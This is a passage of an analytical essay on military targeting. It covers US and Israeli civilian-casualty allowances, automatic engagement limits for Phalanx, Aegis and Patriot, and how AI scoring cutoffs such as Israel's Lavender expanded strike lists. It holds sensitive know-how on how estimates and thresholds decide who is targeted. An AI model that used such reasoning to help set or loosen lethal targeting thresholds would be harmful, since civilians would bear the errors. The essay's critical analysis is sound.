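| Iraq and Syria, 2016 | Up to 10 in some areas | Military Times |

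The law of proportionality did not change between 2003 and 2014, so the fall from 30 to 0 must have had other causes. One was fear of a local backlash in Afghanistan, where commanders were trying to win over the population. The numbers also varied by target. Gersten gave 30 for Osama bin Laden and 0 as typical for a low-level commander.

The zero standard in Iraq and Syria became public in November 2015, when the Pentagon declassified its investigation of a strike that March on an ISIS checkpoint at Hatra, in northern Iraq. The strike probably killed four civilians, including a child. The standard appears in the report as "NCV = 0". BuzzFeed News writes that the strike violated this threshold, but the four deaths alone would not prove that, because an NCV limits only the casualties that planners expect.

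A limit of zero also had military drawbacks. Soon after the bombing of Syria began in September 2014, planners identified seven buildings in Raqqa that ISIS used as headquarters. All seven were lawful targets, but a retired officer told Military Times that commanders had ruled them out because civilians were too close. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues that such restraint goes far beyond what the law requires and can prolong a war, giving a group like ISIS more time to commit atrocities. A former military official told BuzzFeed News that if fighters know the limit is zero, they will never travel without "a woman in the front seat and a child in the back".

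The Pentagon loosened the rules starting in late 2015, and six defense officials anonymously described the new system to Military Times in 2016. Central Command had delegated more approvals to Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the war against ISIS. The number of civilian deaths allowed now depended on the place and the value of the target, and in some areas it reached ten. Such an area might be a single city block, and the permission might last a few hours. The riskiest strikes still went to the White House for approval.

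An intelligence official told BuzzFeed News about asking soldiers in a special operations drone unit how they decided when there were too many civilians. One answered, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." This is a secondhand anecdote about one unit, but it shows how an approval threshold can become a rule for deciding whether to attack.

Getting approval to exceed the threshold does not seem to have been difficult. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in the campaign against ISIS, sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for an allowance of about 15 civilian deaths. Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". That was presumably a figure of speech, but it suggests that the second approval stopped few, if any, of the strikes Gersten asked to carry out. He may have asked only when he had a strong case, and having to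 wake a general could have discouraged weaker requests.

In 2018 the Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the department had not found it "effective or useful", and the Pentagon listed the change among the lessons of the campaign against ISIS. Others have given fuller, differing reasons. Gersten thought that a fixed number was unsuited to the speed and confusion of combat, and that commanders should rely on their training. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who advises the Dutch organization PAX, objected to the estimates themselves and asked why the military would model civilian deaths if it could not trust the numbers. He had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003, and he said that the military never compared expected deaths with actual ones, partly because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015.

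The Pentagon said that its estimation process was rigorous, but that measuring how much a particular software tool reduced civilian casualties was generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who had worked on a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He thought such measurement was feasible, and necessary given the gaps he had seen between predicted and actual harm.

There were also good arguments against removing the NCV. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that setting one forces officials to discuss, before a war, how much civilian harm they will accept. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, saw strong evidence that civilians fare better when the NCV is low. Removing the NCV also does not improve bad estimates of civilian deaths, although such estimates are a good reason to distrust it.

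According to Garlasco, a broader approach called civilian harm mitigation replaced the NCV, with better planning beforehand and investigations afterwards. The Pentagon adopted such a plan in 2022. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025.

The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, excluding those killed in the boat strikes (CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026)). More than 140 of them died in two attacks in Yemen, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). In *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, Zahn (2026) writes that the military has still not accounted for dozens of other victims. A death toll cannot show whether the planners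 of the two attacks expected so many deaths and accepted them, which would be a problem with the allowance, or failed to foresee them, which would be a problem with the estimate.

### Israel's allowances in Gaza

More is known about Israel's allowances in Gaza because of a New York Times investigation published on December 26, 2024. According to a wire report in Nukta, its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped select or check targets.

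Right after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to Dawn's account of the investigation. Officers could now bomb ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, whereas before they had attacked these fighters only when the men were alone outdoors. The order covered thousands of junior fighters and minor military sites. Sorting software, including a program called Lavender, helped supply the names.

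In earlier wars with Hamas, Israeli officers could often approve a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes accept up to five, and rarely ten or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary. A senior officer told the Times that military leaders had changed the rules because they believed Israel's existence was at stake.

The high command accepted a risk to about 100 civilians or more for a few strikes on senior Hamas leaders. An October 8 order limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day, Common Dreams reports, but the military soon dropped any daily limit.

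The estimates became cruder at the same time. Officers often relied on a statistical model that used phone activity to estimate how many people remained in a neighbourhood, instead of watching a particular building. Phone data can improve on an old census, and Garlasco himself had worked on using it for that purpose. But a neighbourhood average can be badly wrong about one house. Suppose each house had ten residents, and phone data show that 60 percent of the people have left. The model predicts four people per house. A house where a family has taken in 30 displaced relatives still counts as four, well under an allowance of 20.

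In one strike the Israeli military killed a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, along with 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. He had escaped an attack in 2014 because the military gave a warning beforehand to protect civilians, but this time it gave no warning, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*.

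The military tightened some of the rules starting in November 2023, but when the investigation appeared, the military still tolerated more civilian deaths than before the war. It acknowledged to the Times that the rules had changed, but said that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods and that Hamas operates among civilians. Most of the details come from anonymous sources, but the sources are numerous, some helped choose targets, and the military did not deny the central point.

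The Times also used figures from Airwars, which had recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people (Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*). These strikes killed at least 2,040 people in total, and there were nearly five times as many of them as Airwars had documented in any comparable period anywhere since it began work in 2014. A much larger allowance would lead to more such strikes, but so would the extraordinary number of bombs Israel was dropping on a very crowded territory, even under the old rules. To separate the two causes, one would need to know what share of all strikes killed 15 or more people before and after the change.

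The attack on the Jabalia refugee camp on October 31, 2023, is one of the few for which Israel published its target and its reasons. Airwars counted at least 126 civilians killed. Israel said it had killed a Hamas battalion commander, Ibrahim Biari, and destroyed tunnels, and that the collapse of the buildings above them was unavoidable. Lattimer argues in *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (2023) that if the planners could foresee the collapse, they should have included it in their estimate of civilian harm.

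A rough calculation supports him. The camp had about 110,000 registered refugees on 1.4 square kilometres, or nearly 80 people per 1,000 square metres. The attack devastated at least 2,500 square metres, where about 200 people would live at that density. Even if half of them had fled, planners should have expected about 100 casualties. Lattimer puts the gap between Israeli and American tolerance at "several orders of magnitude". That seems too high, since 126 is about four times the 30 that Gersten gave for bin Laden, though still roughly eight times the 15 for which Gersten had to wake a general.

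### How allowances add up and errors get through

Suppose an army allows up to 20 expected civilian deaths per strike, and its officers order 500 strikes at that limit. Together, the strikes are expected to kill 10,000 civilians. Headquarters approved the limit for each strike, and each officer approved one strike or a few, but nobody approved the total or had to decide whether the campaign was worth that many deaths.

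The 10,000 is an upper limit. If the average strike had four expected deaths, the total would be 2,000, but nobody would have approved that total either.

A daily limit would help, because somebody would have to choose a total. With a limit of 500 civilian deaths a day, officers could order only 25 strikes at the full allowance of 20 deaths each before they had to stop or ask. But that limit would permit 30,000 deaths over 60 days, so somebody would still need to review the running total.

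The law does not clearly fill this gap. Lattimer takes the usual view that proportionality applies to each attack separately, although lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, points out that the rules for individual planners can fail to cover harm that the wider system causes. A planner who reasonably relies on poor intelligence may break no rule, even if the state could easily have provided better. Margulies argues that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians also binds the state as a whole. On that reading, a government that sets an allowance should keep track of the total number of deaths it allows across strikes.

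Underestimating deaths also raises the real limit above the one in the order. Suppose the order allows 20 expected deaths per strike, but the army's estimates run 30 percent low. If a careful estimate would put the expected deaths from a strike at 25, the officer sees 17.5, or 18 after rounding up, and the strike passes. Strikes with as many as 28 expected deaths can pass this way, so over 500 strikes the upper limit rises from 10,000 expected deaths to 14,000.

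Errors can do harm even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose 100 strikes have 25 expected civilian deaths each, and the method's estimates are 30 percent too low for half of them and 30 percent too high for the other half. The low estimates come out at about 18, so those 50 strikes go ahead on the officer's approval alone. The high estimates come out at about 33, so the other 50 go up to a general. The errors cancel out in the average, but the 50 strikes the officer approved should also have gone to the general.

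Analysts also have some discretion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let them base the calculation on either the nearest building or the weakest one nearby, and note that assuming a stronger building can lower the casualty estimate. Analysts have to apply their chosen technique consistently and tell the commander what they have assumed, but an officer who sees only "18" on a screen doesn't know which technique or assumptions produced it.

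### A trigger for escalation or a licence to kill

Defenders of the NCV say that people misunderstand it. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that it was a way of deciding who could approve an attack, and did not settle whether the attack could go ahead. On this view, an officer with an allowance of 20 still has to weigh the harm against the value of the target, and should refuse a strike that would kill one civilian for no real gain. American and NATO doctrine require that judgment even when expected deaths are below the limit. An army with several levels of command also needs a rule for which decisions go to a higher level, and expected civilian harm seems a better basis for it than, for example, the price of the weapon.

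The official text is less clear-cut than the lawyer's account. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that commanders use the casualty estimate to decide whether the rules permit a strike and who may approve it, and they call the NCV the "primary decision aid". A busy officer could easily approve or reject a strike on that number alone.

The main objection is that no number fixed in advance can be proportionate, because proportionality depends on what each strike achieves. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that no law or doctrine contains a table in which a tank is worth two civilian lives and a command post five. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) compares two strikes on similar tanks. In the first, an enemy tank on a hill next to some houses is holding up an attack by a battalion of about 1,000 soldiers.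 Destroying it quickly is worth a lot and might justify the expected civilian deaths. In the second, the battalion is defending a town from hidden positions, and the tank is slowly approaching past similar houses. Destroying it is worth less, so the same number of deaths may be excessive, but a fixed allowance for tanks would let the officer approve both strikes or neither.

A sliding scale partly solves this problem, since it makes sense to allow more civilian deaths in a strike on bin Laden than in one on a low-level commander. But the scale sets limits by kind of target, so the two tanks would have the same limit.

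Israel's allowance of 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter is harder to defend, since killing one usually achieves little. A commander could reply that killing thousands of them would cripple Hamas. The American law of war manual does permit commanders to judge military advantage in the context of the whole war strategy, as the Lieber Institute notes. But a commander who counts the benefit of 500 strikes should also count the civilian deaths from all 500.

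If the number only determined who must approve a strike, raising it would change little else. Gersten's experience suggests this is the case, since Austin approved everything. Woods's observation that lower numbers mean less civilian harm suggests otherwise. Both could be right if officers prefer to stay under the limit to avoid having to call for approval. In that case, the number would have most of its effect before anyone asks for approval, when planners choose the bomb, the time and the aim point.

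Military records could reveal whether this happens, because many strikes would have estimates just below the limit and few would have estimates just above it. That pattern could arise because planners chose smaller bombs to get under the limit, which saves lives, or because analysts chose assumptions that lowered the estimate, which only avoids a call to request approval.

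## Setting limits of place, time and number for automatic engagement

The order in the truck example allowed up to twelve strikes along one stretch of road over ten nights. If the unit stopped asking for the colonel's signature and let a weapon fire at anything that matched the approved category, setting these limits would be the last decision a human made.

### The parts of an envelope

An envelope consists of a target profile, an area, a duration, a maximum number of engagements and some conditions for stopping. A simple formula shows how the profile, area and duration combine:

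expected wrong matches = innocent vehicles per night × share of them that fit the profile × nights

Suppose 50 innocent trucks use the road each night, and one in 250 looks enough like a rocket launcher to fit the profile. Over ten nights, the weapon will wrongly match about two trucks. If headquarters adds four similar roads, the total rises to about ten. Loosening the profile so that one truck in 50 fits would also produce about ten false matches on the original road alone. A lawyer reading the order would notice four extra roads but might well miss a changed tolerance in a technical annex.

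A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage without improving the choice of targets. Suppose three real launchers also use the road during the ten nights. With five matches expected in all, a cap of twelve would probably never apply. A cap of three would stop the weapon after the first three matches, and about one of those would be an innocent truck. The lower cap is still useful because headquarters would have to review the results before authorizing more engagements.

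Location can sometimes be enough to identify a target. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) recounts an example that American delegates gave at UN talks in 2018. They described a hypothetical autonomous system that could operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, and compared it to artillery fire on ground that is itself a lawful target. Mistaking one building for another there matters much less than mistaking one vehicle for another on a public road, where only the target profile separates launchers from plumbers' vehicles.

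An order that lets a weapon search for a long time depends on a forecast. Someone can check the road just before a ten-minute search, but if the search lasts nine nights, whoever gives the order has to predict what will be on the road on the last night.

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires them to finish engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. According to Deveraux, a weapon that cannot do so must ask an operator for new instructions, and if it cannot reach one, it must destroy itself or return to base. This burdens units whose communications the enemy is jamming, which may be the units that most want such weapons. Time limits are easy to build, but a rule to stop if civilians arrive requires a sensor that can recognize civilians.

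States in the UN expert group on these weapons endorsed limits on much the same things in 2023. Deveraux goes further and argues that people who design a weapon, give it a task and choose when and where to use it are always in control of it. This is partly right, since somebody did choose the road and the ten nights. But this definition of control is so broad that it covers every weapon, so it can't distinguish a careful order from a reckless one. An order to attack one radar within ten minutes and an order to attack every long truck in a province for a month would both count as controlled. It seems better to ask how much of the outcome the people who set the limits could foresee.

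### Phalanx and Aegis

Navies have let weapons fire automatically within standing limits for more than 40 years. Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that fires at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, describes it as built to respond automatically, faster than a human could, to threats seconds from impact. According to a US Navy fact file, Phalanx can search for, evaluate and track a target, fire at it and check the result without an operator.

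The most important limits on a warship's automatic defensive gun are tight. It engages only fast objects closing on the ship, its range is short, and the crew can switch it off. It may stay on for hours, but hardly anything harmless flies at a warship at that speed.

The profile has widened over the years. The current version has an optical sensor and can also engage helicopters, drones and small fast boats, although the fact file describes automatic engagement only for missiles and fast aircraft. The Navy has good reason to keep that distinction, because a small boat may belong to fishermen, while an anti-ship missile has no civilian use. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, cites a Russian exporter that advertises a similar naval gun for use against soldiers on shore.

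Crews set the limits for automatic engagement by Aegis, the system that connects the radars, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. As Montgomery (2019) explains in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, operators enter "doctrine statements" before a deployment. These are if-then rules about an object's range, altitude, course, speed, identity and response to a friend-or-foe signal. An invented example is "if an object is airborne, inbound, within 20 miles, faster than 600 miles an hour and gives no friendly response, engage it". Crews should update the rules when the ship enters another region, because threats differ from place to place.

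Aegis can go from detection to firing on its own, but the Navy normally requires a person to approve the engagement. A keyed switch can also physically disable the launchers. Officers gave Montgomery two reasons for this. They thought that a commanding officer should make the decision to kill, and they didn't trust the system, partly because they didn't understand how the doctrine statements interact. The second reason should worry anyone who thinks setting the parameters is enough control, because an operator may know what each statement does without knowing what they all do together.

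Montgomery nevertheless considers the human step increasingly dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea, sunk by supersonic missiles within five seconds of the alarm because the crew had disabled its launchers. Five seconds is enough time to press a button, but not to investigate anything. *Meaning-less Human Control* similarly concludes that in air defence generally, operators who must approve each engagement at machine speed have, in practice, only a brief chance to veto it.

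### Patriot and the losses of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and according to CSIS's *Patriot*, 18 countries operate it. It needs an operator's authorization to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working on such systems. An engineer told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where very little is friendly. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft, and the Army advised against using the automatic mode when it fielded the system in 1984. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles came too fast for an operator to manage each step, and Patriot's apparent success against them persuaded the Army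 to rely on the automatic mode.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and stopped at least eight, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel. The units also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a jet descending towards an airfield could meet them.

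The battery's crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their only check was whether the object answered a friend-or-foe signal, and it did not. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. A simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified the jet, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about what else was in the sky. They fired, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

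A human crew approved this engagement. They had followed their rules, and American investigators found no negligence, as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. But the crew had almost no information that could contradict the symbol, and the Army had trained them to trust it.

Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody set a launcher to ready, which would give people a second chance to check the target. According to Hawley, radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired automatically, and its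 missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board blamed the friend-or-foe system, which had performed very poorly, as it already had in exercises. It also found that batteries had too little information from other radars, and that Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks, whereas Patriot faced nine Iraqi missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

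Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when the coalition controlled the skies. According to the Defense Science Board, the Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft. Headquarters had left aircraft out of the category of approved targets, but the software labelled them as missiles, which put them back in it.

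Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. Those two losses came in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a tiny error rate per flight becomes a large error rate per shot. Criteria that matched Iraq's actual weapons could have lowered the error rate per shot without anyone having to make decisions faster.

### Iran Air Flight 655

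On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer correctly recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and crew members told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One operator reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what the crew believed they saw.

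The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a machine's wrong classification, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misidentified the airliner themselves. Patriot alone therefore doesn't show that more human control always makes an envelope safer. A rule that blocked any missile launch at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code might have saved the airliner, but an attacker could have exploited it by imitating one. In both cases, a source of information that did not share the error, and enough time to consult it, might have helped.

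### Kill boxes and artillery software

Armies also use envelopes over land, where a person usually fires the weapon. In American doctrine, a kill box is a block of ground and airspace in which aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who established it. In 1991, coalition planners divided much of Iraq and Kuwait into boxes about 30 miles on a side. Commanders open some kill boxes only to attacks from the air and others to artillery fire as well.

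Under doctrine, pilots in a kill box must still identify what they attack and obey the rules of engagement, although the name suggests that everything inside is a target. The box mainly saves them a radio call meant to keep them from bombing friendly troops or flying into friendly shells. But if a munition that attacks whatever fits a profile replaces the pilot, the same box sets the limits within which it may attack, and no person identifies the targets.

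Artillery staffs set limits by type of target. Deveraux describes the attack-guidance matrix, a table of instructions for each phase of an operation and type of munition. Gunners might have instructions to attack enemy mortars immediately and save supply trucks for later. The American fire-control software AFATDS can apply a commander's guidance to each request for fire, check the target against restricted areas on the map and recommend a unit and ammunition. Staff can set it to stop certain missions for a person to review, such as any near a village, and pass others along, such as requests to fire on mortars in open country.

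An observer requests the mission and a gun crew fires it, so a mission that passes the headquarters' preset guidance is not an autonomous attack. But the observer and the crew may both assume that the headquarters has weighed the request, when it may have done so only by entering the guidance days earlier.

### Search munitions, drones and missile defence

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's report, lists "Harpy-class loitering munitions" with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. The Israeli Harpy flies over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the radar. Its target profile is fairly narrow, because few civilians own anything that emits a signal like an air-defence radar's. But it can search a large area for a long time, and its operator can launch it without knowing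 of any particular radar there.

Older munitions usually had tighter limits. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes weapons that release several submunitions, each of which picks a target from a group a human has chosen. If someone has just seen a column of tanks in a field, the submunitions have little chance of picking a wrong target. A munition that searches for a column nobody has seen depends much more on its target profile.

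Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the first American directive on autonomous weapons, considers the difference enormous. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he rejects the argument that Aegis already set the precedent. He thinks the proper comparison is an Aegis ship whose crew set it to full automatic, pointed it at enemy territory and abandoned it.

Deveraux considers a policy of allowing autonomous attacks only on easily recognized targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, but thinks it would make the weapons much less useful. Deveraux prefers to forbid particular things and leave the rest to commanders. But an army fighting a militia would want to attack pickup trucks, which are the vehicles most easily confused with civilian ones.

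Drones in Ukraine have mostly used autonomy at the end of the flight. An operator steers a small drone by video, but jamming often cuts the link as it nears the target. Both sides therefore use drones with software that keeps the camera on an object the operator has marked and steers the drone into it. The software is limited to one object for a few seconds, and the operator has made a real choice of target, but can no longer break off if a soldier raises his hands or a car pulls up alongside. If the software could look for another vehicle of the same type after losing the first, the drone would be a search munition, although it might look exactly the same.

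Missile defence is also moving towards wider limits for automatic engagement. Golden Dome, the American missile shield that Trump announced in 2025, is meant to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. That phase lasts only a few minutes, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile. People would therefore have to make most of the decision beforehand, including how to tell an attack from a satellite launch.

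Drones pose a different problem because many are slow enough to allow a decision but arrive in large numbers. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, reports that Aegis now uses machine learning to filter radar noise and find threats such as cheap drones. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* says current rules let American air-defence crews respond quickly to ballistic missiles but treat slower aircraft and cruise missiles differently. It predicts that better AI will permit faster decisions about those as well. Faster decisions about slower aircraft carry more risk to civilians because that category includes airliners.

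### Why an envelope that works at sea can fail over a town

The usual defence of automatic engagement is that civilians are absent and no human could react in time. The limits of place, time and number need to confine it to situations where both are true. If civilians are absent but there is plenty of time, there is little reason to remove the human. If civilians are present and there is no time, human approval may be useless, but the machine's classification is no more reliable as a result.

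Both conditions are met about as well as they ever are in war when Phalanx engages a missile over open water. Nearly everything that makes that use acceptable is missing when a munition searches a town for military trucks.

| Condition | Missile approaching a ship | Munition searching a town for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Few innocent things fit the profile | Almost nothing harmless flies like that | Delivery trucks and ambulances may fit |
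| An attack harms only the target | Most debris falls into the sea | The blast can reach homes and shops |
| Waiting would be disastrous | Impact is seconds away | A parked truck can usually wait |
| The surroundings stay the same | They change little in a minute | A market opens or a school lets out |
| Someone can stop the attack | The crew is beside the switch | Jamming may cut the link |

Some supporters of autonomous weapons accept limits on where they are used. Deveraux suggests that commanders could forbid them to operate over dense cities, and cites Larry Lewis, the critic of the Pentagon's casualty estimates, as saying that civilians are rare or easy to recognize in some environments.

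A rule that allowed envelopes at sea and banned them over land would be too simple, though. The Persian Gulf in 1988 was open water, but airliners flew above it, and in 2003 the skies over Kuwait were full of friendly jets. On the other hand, the Navy's Phalanx gun has a land-based version that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. A mortar shell carries no people, even above a town, and leaves no time for discussion. Phalanx can use self-destructing rounds, which reduce but don't eliminate the danger to people below.

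The hardest case is what looks like a rocket launcher about to fire from a residential street. People may die while the system waits for human approval, so the lack of time is as good a reason for automatic engagement there as it is at sea. But the target may be a truck full of drainage pipe, and there is no time to check.

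## Sorting people and objects into an approved category

Headquarters describes an approved category in words, but software needs measurements and a rule for how closely a truck or a person must match them. Whoever sets that rule has a good deal of influence over who becomes a target. For example, a truck full of drainage pipe is in danger only if the rule lets the software mistake it for a rocket launcher.

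### Examples, features, scores and cutoffs

Sometimes people write the rule themselves, as Aegis crews do with their doctrine statements. In machine learning, a program derives the rule from examples. Engineers might collect records on 500 known members of an armed group and 50,000 other residents, with the same facts about each person, such as how often he changes phones, whom he calls and where he sleeps. These facts are called features. For an object in a photograph, the features are patterns in the pixels. The program searches for the combination of features that best separates the members from everyone else. It can then score people whose membership is unknown, with higher scores for those who more closely resemble the known members.

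The results depend heavily on the examples. If the 500 known members include 50 cooks, the program will give high scores to people who live like cooks, even if the order covers only fighters.

A score of 80 out of 100 can be read as an 80 percent chance that a person is a member only if somebody has checked that about 80 of every 100 people with that score really are members. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a program for recognizing military targets that was right only 25 percent of the time, although its confidence figure was 90 percent. An Air Force official blamed the training data.

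To turn scores into a list, someone has to choose a cutoff and treat everyone above it as a member. An engineer can change the cutoff in a moment, which changes who is on the list even though the order still reads "members of the armed group".

### What a looser cutoff costs

Suppose that 20,000 of the 1,000,000 adults in a region belong to an armed group. With a strict cutoff, a tool correctly flags 90 percent of the members and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other 980,000. With a looser cutoff, it correctly flags 95 percent of the members and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others.

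| | Strict cutoff | Looser cutoff | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members on the list | 18,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags | 4,900 | 19,600 | 14,700 |
| Total on the list | 22,900 | 38,600 | 15,700 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 21% | 51% | 94% |

Even with the strict cutoff, which correctly clears 99.5 percent of non-members, more than one in five people on the list are not members. There are 49 non-members for every member, so a small error rate among non-members puts many of them on the list. If the region had only 2,000 members, the same cutoff would list 1,800 members and 4,990 others, and nearly three-quarters of the list would be wrong. The share of wrong names that an army measures in one district may therefore be useless as a guide to the next.

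A commander should check the last column before loosening the cutoff. Only about one in 16 of the additional people flagged as a result is a member, so each additional member found comes with almost 15 wrong flags.

The civilian harm allowance does not limit this, because it covers only the neighbours. If the army struck all 15,700 added people and each strike also killed three neighbours, it would record 15,700 fighters and 47,100 civilians killed, or three civilians per fighter. But only 1,000 of the added people are fighters, so the strikes would actually have killed 61,800 civilians.

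A loose cutoff can still be sensible if analysts use the list only to decide whose files to read next. A wrong flag then wastes an hour of an analyst's time, and missing a member may do more harm. The danger comes when an army draws up a list for research and later starts using it for strikes.

### Lavender

Six Israeli intelligence officers described a change of that kind in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. All six had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI that generated targets. They said the Lavender system used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be an active fighter in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

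The officers did not list Lavender's features. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples for a similar "target machine", such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. He writes that people choose the first features and the machine later finds others by itself. A war that drives civilians from their homes would make all three example traits more common among them.

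Before the war, officers gathered evidence individually on each commander the army bombed at home. After October 7, the army approved bombing ordinary fighters at home as well, a category that covered tens of thousands of people. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the army did not know who the junior fighters were. Lavender supplied names, and four officers said it had flagged about 37,000 people, a figure B. described as the peak.

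#### The 10 percent error rate

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the Lavender program had selected. They found that the program was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had flagged someone.

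If 10 percent of 37,000 flags were wrong, that was about 3,700 people, or fewer than two in every thousand residents of Gaza.

The checkers' definition of a correct identification matters more than the sample size. If the sample was 300 people, chance alone would put the true error rate at that time between roughly 7 and 13 percent. Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries and police, so a clerk could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. Suppose that of every 100 people in the sample, 10 had no connection to Hamas and another 15 were policemen or clerks. A check of affiliation would give 90 percent accuracy, but 25 of the 100 would not be fighters. B. understood the 10 percent as people outside the military wing, which is a stricter test, but it is unclear from the published account which test the checkers used.

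A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry among the examples of operatives used to train the program. The program would then have given higher scores to other people whose phone use resembled theirs.

Lavender also wrongly flagged relatives of militants, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using phones that had belonged to militants. B. said that most of its mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man, whom the air force then bombed along with his family.

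#### The shifting cutoff

The sample also applied only to the cutoff in use at the time. According to B., commanders kept demanding more targets, and on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Lowering the threshold would normally raise the share of wrong flags, as in the example above, so the 10 percent figure cannot be applied to those days. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program also began to list civil defence staff and police officers.

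Fairly junior people could make such decisions. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. He later thought that this had been a serious decision and that nobody at a high level had made it. One such system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a listed person entered his family home.

#### Twenty seconds to hear whether the target is a man

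The officers said the only identity check left for junior fighters was to make sure the target was male. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to listen to a voice, and checked dozens a day. A strike could then go ahead if the estimated civilian deaths were within the allowance of 15 or 20. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

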